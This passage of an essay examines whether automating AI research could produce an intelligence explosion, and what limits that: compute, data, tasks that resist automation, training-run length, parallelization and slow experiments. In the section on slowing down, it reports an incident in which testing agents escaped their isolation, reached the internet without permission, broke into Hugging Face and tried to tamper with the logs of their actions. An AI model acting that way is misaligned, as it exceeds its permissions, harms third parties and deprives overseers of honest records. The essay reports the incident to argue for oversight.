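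They expect the largest gains where it is cheap to check whether a change worked, as with code that makes a finished model run faster. They expect smaller gains in designing new kinds of networks, where testing an idea properly can take an expensive training run.

A narrow system might still lead to broader progress. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a system working to raise its benchmark scores discovers how to learn from very few examples and keep learning after its release. A model that could do that would need much less data about factories or hospitals, so the shortage of data that had kept the acceleration narrow would matter far less.

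## What could limit the feedback loop

An AI company needs chips for its experiments, data to train on, people for the tasks that AI can't do, and time for each training run to finish. Any of these could hold up progress, however many AI researchers the company can run. Most economic models of the feedback loop instead assume that extra AI labour can make up for a shortage of anything else.

### Compute for experiments

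If a company gained a million AI researchers overnight but no new chips, it would soon have far more ideas than it could test. How much this would matter depends on how far thinking can replace experiments. Researchers who design their experiments well and can predict which ones will fail need fewer of them, but they still have to run some.

Economists describe this trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which Demirer and colleagues put at 0.25 for the stages of software production. If *σ* is above 1, more labour can always make up for a lack of compute, but below 1, compute limits how much extra labour can add. For example, with *σ* at 0.5, equal weights on labour and compute, and no additional compute, an infinite number of researchers would only double the company's research effort.

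Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this means for an explosion on a fixed stock of chips. Their conditions use the two exponents of the growth equation, *λ* for the effect of more research effort and *β* for how fast ideas get harder to find:

- If *σ* is above 1, progress accelerates when *λ* is greater than *β*, or in other words when *r* is above 1.
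- If *σ* is exactly 1 and labour and compute have equal weights, *λ* has to be more than twice *β*, so *r* has to be above 2.
- If *σ* is below 1, *β* has to be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as software improves.

If ideas got easier to find, a constant number of human researchers could set off an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, so a *σ* below 1 would more or less rule out an explosion from software alone.

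To estimate *σ*, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, of staff, wages, chip prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages. If compute and staff can replace each other, the companies should have shifted heavily towards compute, and they did. Whitfill and Wu get a *σ* of 2.58, so a 1% fall in the relative price of compute went with a rise of about 2.6% in compute per employee. On this estimate, a shortage of chips would not stop an explosion.

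But larger models may need larger experiments. A trick that works on a tiny model might do nothing for one a million times its size, so researchers may have to test it close to full scale. In their second version, Whitfill and Wu count experiments of that size instead of raw compute. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, because the leading models grew faster than chips got cheaper. Yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on compute, as would be expected if they had no substitute for it. The second estimate of *σ* is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative *σ*, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If *σ* is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

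The same data support opposite conclusions, depending on whether a researcher needs a certain amount of compute or a certain fraction of a full training run. Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. A constant error in the ratio would not matter. But using one ratio throughout also assumes that the number of full-scale experiments a company could run stayed the same all decade, and if that number changed, the second estimate could be badly wrong. Epoch AI has found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments, which is hard to reconcile with a ratio of one to three. The companies may also have bought more compute because they learned that bigger models work better, rather than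 because it got cheaper.

More efficient algorithms don't remove this bottleneck by themselves. Chan and colleagues point out that such algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs in the same proportion, so the number of full-scale experiments that fit on a given stock of chips stays the same. Learning more from small experiments would help. If a researcher can extrapolate reliably from runs a thousandth of the full size, the same chips allow a thousand times as many tests. Even so, a single improvement like this doesn't change Whitfill and Wu's conditions, because it raises the limit once and the growing AI workforce then reaches the new limit. An explosion would continue only if extrapolation kept getting better.

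Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales and might well learn to do it better. The NanoGPT contestant who said that ideas were the bottleneck was working on a small model that trains in minutes, which makes experiments unusually quick to run.

### Methods that pay off only at scale

The value of small experiments also depends on what there is to discover. Researchers had estimated that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) investigates where this estimated gain came from.

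Gundlach and colleagues took a small Transformer, replaced its modern components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch to the Transformer from its predecessor, the LSTM, made small-scale training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Even after adding published estimates for better data and other changes they couldn't test, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain at this scale.

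Much of the missing gain seems to depend on size. In training runs at a range of sizes, the Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to 2023 compute budgets gives a factor of 352 for the switch to Transformers. A better way of dividing compute between a larger model and more text contributes another factor of 3.7, and all other changes together contribute 2.6. Multiplied together, these come to about 3,360, still well short of 22,000. The first two changes account for 88% of that gain, measured in doublings.

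A lot of what looks like steady progress in algorithms may therefore come from companies using more compute each year with methods they already have. That part of the progress would stop if the stock of chips were fixed. Davidson and Houlden lowered their estimate of *r* for a similar reason. New methods would also be harder to discover. The next method as important as the Transformer could look useless or even harmful in a small experiment, and AI researchers who only had enough compute for small experiments would discard it.

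Gundlach and colleagues also show that the measured pace depends on the baseline. "Mixture-of-experts" models, which use only part of the network for each word, are about twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers at any size. As such models grow, their efficiency rises by 63% a year compared with an LSTM of the same budget, but not at all compared with an ordinary Transformer. Anyone who estimates *r* from historical efficiency gains has to choose a baseline, and that choice can determine the result.

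The evidence has gaps. The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the factor of 352 comes from extending a fitted curve far beyond that size. The study also ends in 2023, before companies trained models to reason at length, which by another estimate was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Today's companies already operate at a scale where methods like the Transformer bring large gains. If their AI researchers found another such method, the companies would get most of its benefit immediately and miss only the further gains that come from growing.

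Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* likewise distinguishes what historical data can show about scale from the relevant question of whether better algorithms could drive a takeoff while total compute stays constant.

### Data

These estimates usually count all gains that don't come from extra compute as algorithmic progress, including gains from better training data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that data expl。ains a large fraction of this progress. He can think of few truly algorithmic changes from the past three years that had a massive impact. His main example of one is training on problems whose answers a program can check, which itself depends on having good problems. He suggests that Muon, the best-known product of the NanoGPT speedrun, may be one of the minor improvements.

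In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested the idea by comparing model designs and training data from 2019 with later ones. The older data set, OpenWebText, contains about nine billion tokens from pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb, from 2025, draws on the whole web, with a trained classifier picking text likely to improve a model. Better data made a larger difference than better model designs, but Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that the work on models was much less important.

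Gundlach and colleagues, by contrast, credit better data with a factor of three at most, and consider even that highly uncertain. The results may not conflict, because Gundlach and colleagues didn't try to compare data sets. They measured how well a model predicts text, which depends on the text chosen, so such a comparison would have been difficult.

Even if Millidge is right, data will not necessarily limit the feedback loop. Filtering web pages and writing practice problems are research tasks, and AI can do much of both. The classifier used to filter UltraFineWeb is a small AI model. The supply of raw text is a harder constraint. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress past 2028. Human experts can write more examples, but they may have little to teach a system that is better than they are.

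AI companies have partly solved the problem of limited training data in mathematics and programming by letting models learn from their own scored attempts. AI research suits the same approach, because an agent can change training code and see whether the model trains faster. In biology, checking an attempt may require a slow and expensive experiment. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a more general argument, from earlier work on language models, that data won't run out. On that view, most algorithmic progress lets a model learn more from the same data, so the need for new data falls as algorithms improve.

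However, automatic scoring also uses compute. Checking a proof takes very little, but checking whether a new network design is better requires training a network that uses it. For that kind of research, replacing scarce data with scored attempts uses up compute available for experiments.

### Tasks that resist automation

Brooks's arithmetic for programming also applies to research. If AI does a share *s* of the work *k* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

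1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. With *s* at 80% and *k* at 10, the factor is only about 3.6, and people's part of the work now takes up 71% of the remaining time. Making AI a thousand times as fast instead of ten raises the factor to just under 5. Handing over another tenth of the work, with *k* still at 10, raises it to 5.3. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies the formula to science in general. If AI does 40% of the work 90 times as fast, the whole gets done only about 1.65 times as fast.

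The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because it leaves people where they were. When AI takes over the coding, a company can move its programmers to whatever AI still can't do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a ceiling that allows for this. With *L* people, a share *α* of tasks automated and unlimited compute, research capacity can't exceed

*L* / (1 − *α*)^(1/(1 − *σ*))

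where *σ* is now the elasticity of substitution between different research tasks and has to be below 1. If research needs every task in fixed proportions, *σ* is 0 and the ceiling at 80% automation is five times the human workforce, the same as Amdahl's limit. With *σ* at a half it is 25 times. The company can then partly make up for scarce human judgement with more of the automated work, for example by running a hundred experiments instead of carefully choosing ten. At 99% automation, the two ceilings are 100 and 10,000 times the workforce.

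So the last few per cent of tasks matter enormously, and so does *σ*, which nobody has measured for AI research. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* argues that how much AI speeds up any field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. AI companies publish some information about the first two, but Chan and colleagues concede that there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would hold back the rest. OpenAI reports that its agents do a great deal of coding and very little high-level planning, which suggests that planning may be one of those tasks.

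The best reply is that the list of such tasks keeps getting shorter. Each time the human share halves, from 20% to 10% and then to 5%, Amdahl's limit doubles. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth in their model as long as automation advances fast enough. That is a demanding condition. If *σ* is 0 and the human share halves every year, the limit doubles every year, which is steady exponential growth. For the growth rate of research capacity to keep rising, the human share would have to halve at ever shorter intervals, even though the remaining tasks are presumably the hardest.

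### The length of one round

A company trains an AI model, uses it to help design the next one, and then has to train that one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, and shows that whether AI progress could ever follow a curve to infinity depends on it. The growth equation leaves this time out because it treats improvement as continuous, as if each new idea immediately made every AI researcher slightly better.

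If every round takes at least a week, only a finite number of rounds fit in before any given date. Each brings a finite gain, so AI can't become infinitely capable by that date, however fast the gains grow. For that to happen, the rounds would have to shrink toward zero quickly enough that their total length stays finite. Rounds of a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on don't shrink fast enough, because their total length grows without limit. Halving the length each time is fast enough, even if every round adds the same gain.

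Growth without a singularity can still be extremely fast. In one of Ord's examples, each round adds the square of the current level. If this growth were continuous, the level would reach infinity at a finite date. With rounds of fixed length, a level that starts at 1 rises to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, then passes 3 million on the fifth round. This is faster than any exponential, but the level always stays finite. If each round took three months, the level would pass 3 million after 15 months. Ord's result is therefore only a weak argument against a very large acceleration, though it is a strong argument against literally infinite growth.

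The length of training runs is a more practical limit. If each run takes three months and a company has to finish one before starting the next, it can do at most four a year. Algorithmic efficiency now triples once a year. At ten times that pace, it would triple ten times a year, for a total gain of about 59,000 times. Training would then have to become about 16 times as efficient from each run to the next, compared with about 1.3 times in three months today. AI researchers would have to put a great many improvements into each run and get nearly all of them right from small experiments.

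Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could avoid full training runs by repeatedly improving the same model through post-training. Forethought also expects such updates to take much less time, in some cases only days. A company could also use better algorithms to shorten the full run. A tenfold gain in training efficiency would let it produce the same model in nine days instead of three months, but using the whole gain for speed would leave the model no more capable. Ord expects that training can't get shorter indefinitely. Chan and colleagues say they lack direct evidence of how much the slow steps would hold back progress.

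Forethought estimates that AI progress could in theory reach at most about a hundred times its recent pace, with the effective compute behind AI models doubling every day or so. This estimate is very rough, and technical or human bottlenecks could keep the real maximum much lower.

### Too many researchers at once

A company with millions of AI researchers could try to make up for slow rounds by doing everything at once. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) argues that growth models greatly overestimate how well this would work.

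Doubling everything that goes into a factory at least doubles its output, because the added inputs can do the same work as the original ones. But if two teams do the same research, the second copy of the result is worth almost nothing. Even in growth models that allow for some duplication, every doubling of the workforce speeds up progress by the same proportion, so with enough researchers any speed is possible. Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to improve a robot factory. However many engineers join the team, they won't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements, probably several times over.

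He sees two obstacles in AI research. First, each step of a training run needs the result of the one before. More chips allow more runs in parallel, but shortening a single run takes better technology, such as faster chips. Second, researchers have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine them.

This second part should be easier for AI systems than for people. New copies can start with all their colleagues' knowledge and share code and experiment logs, without years of training. Trammell expects the number of researchers who can usefully work together to rise sharply, but not without limit, when AI replaces people. Copies of one model also tend to share biases. He suspects that a hundred Einsteins would have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr, though developers may eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than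 human ones.

The long-run outcome depends on how fast the limit on useful parallel work rises. If it rises as fast as the AI workforce grows, the simple models hold. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology as a whole, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it rises more slowly still, automation may make AI progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely. In that case, an *r* above 1 is still necessary for an explosion but no longer enough.

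Nobody knows how fast this ceiling has risen or will rise. Trammell suggests giving the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, to larger and larger groups of agents for a fixed time, to see when the extra agents start duplicating work. GPT-5.5's attempt at the speedrun gives some reason to expect duplication, since most of its variants changed the same few settings.

### AI that pays for more chips

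More compute would ease several of these limits together, since it would allow more experiments and larger models. AI could help to provide it, by designing better chips and eventually by running the factories. Forethought compares these two feedback loops with the one in software:

| Feedback loop | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone accelerates | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
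| Software | Training a new model: about 3 months | about 50% | a factor of about 10^12 |
| Chip technology | Changing the factories and making the new chips: many months | about 65% | about 10^6 |
| Chip production | Building new factories: years | about 80% | about 10^5 with energy captured on Earth |

The slower loops are more likely to accelerate. In chip technology, the returns to research effort have historically been far above 1. In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, as long as raw materials last, and any improvement in the robots adds to that growth. Forethought estimates that the three loops together have about a 90% chance of accelerating. The percentages are rough judgements and leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

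In one scenario that Forethought finds fairly plausible, a rapid explosion in software slows down after a roughly thousandfold gain, and better chips and more factories later produce slower explosions. The shortage of compute would be temporary but would last for years, so new chips matter a great deal for how far AI progress eventually goes but very little for whether it could happen in days.

The existing chip industry may also be close to a limit. In *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), Redwood Research guessed that AI chips took up about 15% of the capacity of chip factories, so that share could double fewer than three times before reaching 100%. It expected the growth of compute to slow by perhaps 2029, for lack of factories or investment, and AI progress to slow two or three years after that. Cunningham and colleagues list electric power and the growth of the wider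 economy as other possible constraints.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model economic feedback as well as technological feedback. Research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and the extra economic output pays for more research in every sector. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, they automate all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth reaches a singularity within six years. This suggests that a little automation in other sectors could greatly strengthen the feedback loop in software.

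The simulation is better evidence that growth could accelerate than that anything dramatic would happen in year six. A singularity requires the generation time to approach zero, but a new chip factory takes years to build.

### Slowing down on purpose

People can also decide to limit the pace. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026. A single month's pause delays everything after it by a month but doesn't change the rate of progress. But if a company adds a month of safety checks to every three-month round, it gets three rounds a year instead of four. If each round doubles the quality of its software, the yearly gain falls from a factor of 16 to a factor of 8.

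The pauses in 2026 slowed progress slightly at most, since METR still found faster progress at Anthropic that autumn. In November, Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, thought AI development was unlikely to slow down soon, according to BetaKit.

The main argument for going slower is that AI systems that do research are hard to supervise. Chan and colleagues give an example from 2026, when OpenAI set roughly 1,200 agents to work on security tests. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. If systems like these design their own successors, a fault in one generation could carry over into the next.

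Chan and colleagues want governments to consider several ways to control the pace. Companies might have to meet safety requirements before they expand automated research, or limit how much their models' abilities grow in each period. Governments could supervise the data centres that run such research and prepare ways to pause particular jobs there. Ord mentions similar options, including compulsory pauses when AI reaches certain levels of ability and bans on some approaches to self-improvement. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could abuse these powers, for example by slowing every company except one it favours.

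Competition makes voluntary limits hard to keep, and faster progress makes them even harder. At today's pace, a company that pauses for a month loses a month of progress to any rival that keeps going. If AI research were running ten times as fast, the company would lose progress that now takes ten months. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare tools for checking compliance with an agreement before an explosion begins, because progress during one would be too fast for normal policymaking.

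## From faster AI research to faster technology

Faster AI research gives companies better models sooner. Medicine, energy and manufacturing benefit only when somebody uses those models to invent something, tests it, builds it and persuades other people to adopt it. How much faster these fields advance therefore depends on how much of that work is thinking and how long the rest takes.

### Research labour that grows 25-fold a year

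The most detailed case for a large speed-up is MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. It starts with the growth of AI's research effort, measured as the number of human researchers, working remotely, who would contribute as much. The cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year. For example, a million tokens from GPT-3.5 cost $20 in late 2022, and a million from a better model cost about $0.04 by early 2025. The compute available for running models also grows about 2.5-fold a year. Together these trends allow the number of AI researchers to grow 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers grows by about 4%.

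MacAskill and Moorhouse say AI effort is growing 600 times faster than human effort, because 2,400% a year is 600 times 4%. Measured in doublings, it is growing only about 80 times faster, because AI effort doubles 4.6 times a year and human effort doubles once in 18 years. The argument works with either number.

While AI does a small part of the world's research, this growth hardly affects the total. Once AI contributes as much as all human researchers, the total grows almost as fast as AI's contribution. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to reach that point within two decades, and quite possibly within one. In their cautious projection for the following decade, research effort still grows fivefold a year, or ten-million-fold in total, even though training runs have stopped growing and there is no software feedback loop.

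They then estimate how much effort it would take to make a century of progress in ten years. They use the same kind of growth equation as the models of AI progress, but apply it to all technology instead of AI software. They take *λ* = 0.75 and *β* = 2.4 from Bloom and colleagues' work on the American economy. These values make *r* about 0.3, far below the estimates for AI software. At that value, technological progress as a whole would not accelerate on its own, but their argument doesn't depend on that, because the growing AI workforce continues to drive progress.

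To make technology improve ten times as fast at once, research effort has to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or 21.5. The easy ideas then run out ten times as fast too, so effort has to keep growing by 40% a year instead of 4%. Over ten years, the total increase is

21.5 × 1.4^10 ≈ 620

and the cautious projection exceeds this by a factor of about 16,000. Put into the equation, it yields more than 300 years of progress in the decade.

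Research also needs laboratories and people to work in them. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore give thinking a weight of 70% in research effort and hold the remaining 30%, the physical part, fixed. They base the 70% on labour's share of American research spending. Under their formula, thinking then has to grow by a factor of about 7,400 instead of 620. They round this up to 10,000, and the cautious projection still exceeds that by a factor of a thousand.

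They also consider a more pessimistic case, which they credit to Trammell. Suppose researchers do the tasks that can run in parallel first, until almost all the remaining work is experiments that must be done in sequence. The pace might then rise only with the logarithm of research effort. A ten-million-fold increase in effort would make technology advance about 13 times as fast, even before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that in this case their conclusion "no longer seems clear".

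### What more intelligence is worth

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, asks what runs short once intelligence is plentiful. An air force with too few planes gains little from more pilots, and a laboratory may gain little from more ideas. He imagines millions of copies of an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Then he lists what would still hold it back:

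- Cells, animals and hardware have their own speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Some fields lack data. Particle physicists already have more theories than their accelerators can test.
- Some systems are chaotic, so even vastly more computing power would predict them only slightly further ahead.
- Laws, habits and the need to avoid harming people rule out many shortcuts.
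- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the minimum energy for erasing a bit of information.

Amodei nevertheless expects high returns to intelligence in biology, his former field. He thinks that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half its progress. Most are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as genome sequencing and the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He argues that talent limits how often they come, since the same few people often make several of them and projects that nobody expected much from often succeed. Some discoveries also come long after they became possible. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but it took another 25 years for anyone to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

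This evidence is suggestive, but hindsight makes it look stronger than it is. A connection that looks obvious now was one of thousands that biologists could have pursued, and most of the others would have wasted years of laboratory work. People who make several discoveries may have better laboratories and more money, as well as more talent.

From this, Amodei guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, which is how he gets 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years. He is open to a thousand years of progress in that time but very sceptical of a hundred years in one. A fixed delay in research would make these positions consistent, even though the thousand years would need an equal or faster average pace. Suppose every important discovery takes two years of experiments, however many projects run side by side. After one year no project would have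 finished, but after five years a huge number could each have completed two rounds.

A fixed delay weakens predictions of change within days more than predictions of change over longer periods. Amodei himself rejects the idea that AI would transform the world in "seconds or days", because building hardware and running biological experiments take time.

### The weakest link

In 2017 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones studied a more general version of this problem, treating AI as the latest stage of automation in an economy that needs many different tasks. If the tasks can't replace one another, the essential ones that are hard to improve hold back growth. They also found that growth could explode if AI automated every task, in research as well as production.

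Jones (2026) gives the example of computers in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. The computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put numbers on the argument. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share *s* of the economy, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

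(1 / (1 − *s*))^(*σ* / (1 − *σ*))

where *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. They set it at 0.3. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1%. Unlimited cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise it by less than a fifth. Even 95% automation would multiply output by only 3.6.

These calculations leave out what the replaced workers would do next. If they moved to tasks that AI couldn't do, output would rise further. The calculations also keep the list of automated tasks fixed, although better technology would lengthen it.

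Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which new ideas improve machines and increase automation, which speeds up the search for more ideas. When machines improve at the rate they have in American business since 1950, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. When the whole economy behaves as the computer industry has, growth accelerates until incomes become infinite in the model, but not until around 2060. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls towards the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume to be 0.5% a year.

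The historical part of their work supports the idea that the range of automated tasks matters more than how well machines do each one. They estimate that if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, American business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth since then. But they asked ChatGPT when each task became automated, a step they call "heroic", and halving its estimates nearly eliminates the measured gap between the progress of machines and of people. The paper is also a draft, so its numbers may change.

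*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of the disagreement over growth to weak links. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects annual growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, mainly because automation would come sooner. History can't settle this disagreement, because no earlier computer could decide which matrix to invert, whereas an AI researcher might. The comparison with transistors may therefore underestimate AI, as the history of compilers does. The transistor comparison is still a good one for physical work, which AI models can't yet take over on their own.

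The elasticity also explains why MacAskill and Moorhouse reach such a different answer. Their formula for physical research sets it at 1, so enough extra thinking can always make up for a shortage of laboratories. With their weights but an elasticity of 0.3, infinite thinking would multiply research effort by only about 1.7 and make technology advance less than 1.5 times as fast. At 0.5, technology would advance about 2.5 times as fast. Both values eliminate the thousandfold margin. Jones and Tonetti chose 0.3 for tasks across the economy, and the right value for thought and experiment in research could be quite different. But the margin depends so much on the elasticity that it offers little reassurance.

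MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that the average pace across fields matters, not the pace of the slowest one. Medicine could stand still, and there could still be a century of progress overall if mathematics and computer science advanced enough. Averaging is a reasonable way to measure how much humanity would discover. It is less convincing for the economy, because people spend less on a product once it becomes very cheap, unless they buy much more of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge in a footnote that a fast-improving industry can shrink for this reason, so that its progress counts for less in the total.

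### How long a drug takes

Drug development is a useful test, because it combines a lot of thinking with a lot of waiting. In 2010 Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly published typical durations that add up to 13.5 years. The shares of thinking in this table are rough assumptions, and cover reading, designing, planning and analysing:

| Stage | Typical length | Assumed share of thinking | Length if thinking took no time |
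|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a promising molecule and improving it | 4.5 years | 50% | 2.25 years |
| Safety tests before human trials | 1 year | 20% | 0.8 years |
| Three phases of trials in people | 6.5 years | 10% | 5.85 years |
| Approval, manufacture and launch | 1.5 years | 33% | 1 year |
| Total | 13.5 years | 27% | 9.9 years |

Infinitely fast thinking would make the whole process 1.36 times as fast. If AI could also identify the right molecule immediately, eliminating the first stage, the process would be about 1.8 times as fast.

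Amodei has a good answer to this sort of calculation. He argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, so a company needs a very large trial to tell its effect from chance. A drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients, because the number needed falls with the square of the effect. The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 worked very well and won approval in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough. If AI designed much better drugs, he expects development to take about a year from start to finish, 13.5 times as fast as the total in the table.

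The vaccine trials had other advantages, however. Infections were so common that the companies soon had enough cases to compare, and they began manufacturing before they had approval. A smaller trial saves time on recruiting patients, but it can't show any sooner whether they survive for five years. Trials of drugs against ageing would involve the longest wait, and Amodei hopes researchers will find early signs in the body that predict the long-term result.

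Medicine could also advance faster even if each drug took as long to develop as it does now. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI chose candidates so well that half of them succeeded, the same number of trials would yield five times as many drugs. Companies could also run more trials at once, as long as they found enough patients and doctors. A tenfold speed-up of medicine over a decade is therefore less far-fetched than the table suggests, and most of the gain would come from better drug candidates and simultaneous trials.

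### A century in ten days

Working in parallel doesn't help when the whole period is shorter than a single trial. At 3,650 times today's pace, a drug would have to go from first idea to pharmacy in about 32 hours.

Under the formula for partial speed-ups, a process can become at most 1/*u* times as fast if a share *u* of its original time can't be shortened. A century of progress would therefore take at least ten years if that share is 10%, and at least one year if it is 1%. To fit the century into ten days, the share could be no more than 1/3,650, which is less than 0.03%, or about half an hour of a researcher's working year. Even at that limit, everything else would have to take no time at all.

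Research could average a century of progress in ten days even if most of it did not speed up at all. If a tenth of all research ran 36,500 times as fast and the rest stayed at its current speed, the average speedup would be about 3,650. In ten days, the fast fields would advance by a thousand years and the others by ten days, which few people would recognise as a century of technological progress.

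### Ways round the waiting

The share of research that is hard to speed up can change. Amodei expects obstacles to slow AI down badly at first, and AI to find ways around more and more of them over time.

Simulation can replace some experiments. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experimental methods would have needed 80 years to match one year of its output. They add that a predicted structure doesn't explain everything a protein does, and that experiments reveal details a drug designer needs. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. Few other parts of biology have such a collection, so laboratories would first have to do the experiments to build one. MacAskill and Moorhouse also see promise for simulation in synthetic biology, materials science,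 robotics, and predicting how the body absorbs and breaks down drugs.

Researchers can also run experiments side by side instead of waiting for each result. Suppose a project needs 20 two-week rounds of experiments, and researchers use each result to choose what to try next. If each round had two possible results, a laboratory that ran 15 experiments at once could cover every path through four rounds and finish in ten weeks instead of forty. To finish in two weeks, it would need to run about a million experiments at once, and real experiments have many more than two possible results. Researchers could skip most of these experiments if AI predicted the likely results. Still, the number of experiments needed rises steeply as the project gets shorter, and the project would take at least two weeks however many laboratories worked on it.

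Robots could do the manual work in laboratories. A robot that runs day and night works 168 hours a week, about four times a technician's 40. This would speed up steps that wait for a person, but not steps that wait for cells to grow. Laboratory robots already do some routine work. MacAskill and Moorhouse judged general-purpose robots in 2025 to be about as dexterous as an extremely drunk person. Better AI could solve the problem of controlling them, and mass production could make them cheap.

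MacAskill and Moorhouse model the second step on solar power, whose price per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976 while installed capacity grew more than 100,000-fold, a fall of about 27% for each doubling of capacity. Robots might follow a similar curve, but each doubling would require building factories, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a gradual start because people would have to help build the first generations of robots.

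These methods could plausibly turn a modest speed-up into a large one over ten or twenty years. But most of them first need new equipment or data, which take time to produce, so they are least useful just as AI ability surges.

### Fields that need few experiments

If waiting is the main obstacle, fields should speed up in order of how little waiting they involve.

| Field | How researchers test an idea | What they may have to wait for |
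|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Check a proof | Almost nothing |
| Software | Run the program | Large tests and users' reactions |
| Materials | Simulate, then make and measure a sample | Production trials, and wear over years of use |
| Medicine | Try it on cells, animals and people | Growth, disease and recovery |
| Energy | Build a pilot plant | Construction, permits and grid connections |
| Particle physics | Compare theories with collision data | A bigger accelerator |

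Mathematics has moved fastest. In July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems from Epoch AI. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026 and then solved the one problem that no AI had solved before. Because the problems have known answers, this result measures skill at solving problems rather than the ability to discover new mathematics.

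OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics manuscripts in October 2026 is closer to research. An unreleased model wrote them, as The Next Web reports in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. For these, people mainly have to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims and decide whether the result is worth knowing. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, so specialists must work through them before they can be accepted. The specialists work no faster than before, so even in mathematics some human work does not speed up.

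Few technologies are held up by the lack of a theorem, though. Making a decade of mathematical progress in a month would change mathematics enormously but might hardly affect the cost of electricity.

In biology, the best-known recent case is in dispute. In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen then said that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, as The New York Times reports in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If the group is right, Claude's contribution depended on years of human work, and the discovery doesn't count as four years of biology done in a few days. Claude could still have saved people time on the last step, but nobody can tell how much without knowing what the group would have found on its own.

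Chan and colleagues suggest that slow experiments may also delay the training of AI for biology. The fields with the slowest experiments may therefore also get the least capable AI. This is the gap between narrow and broad abilities that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

### From invention to use

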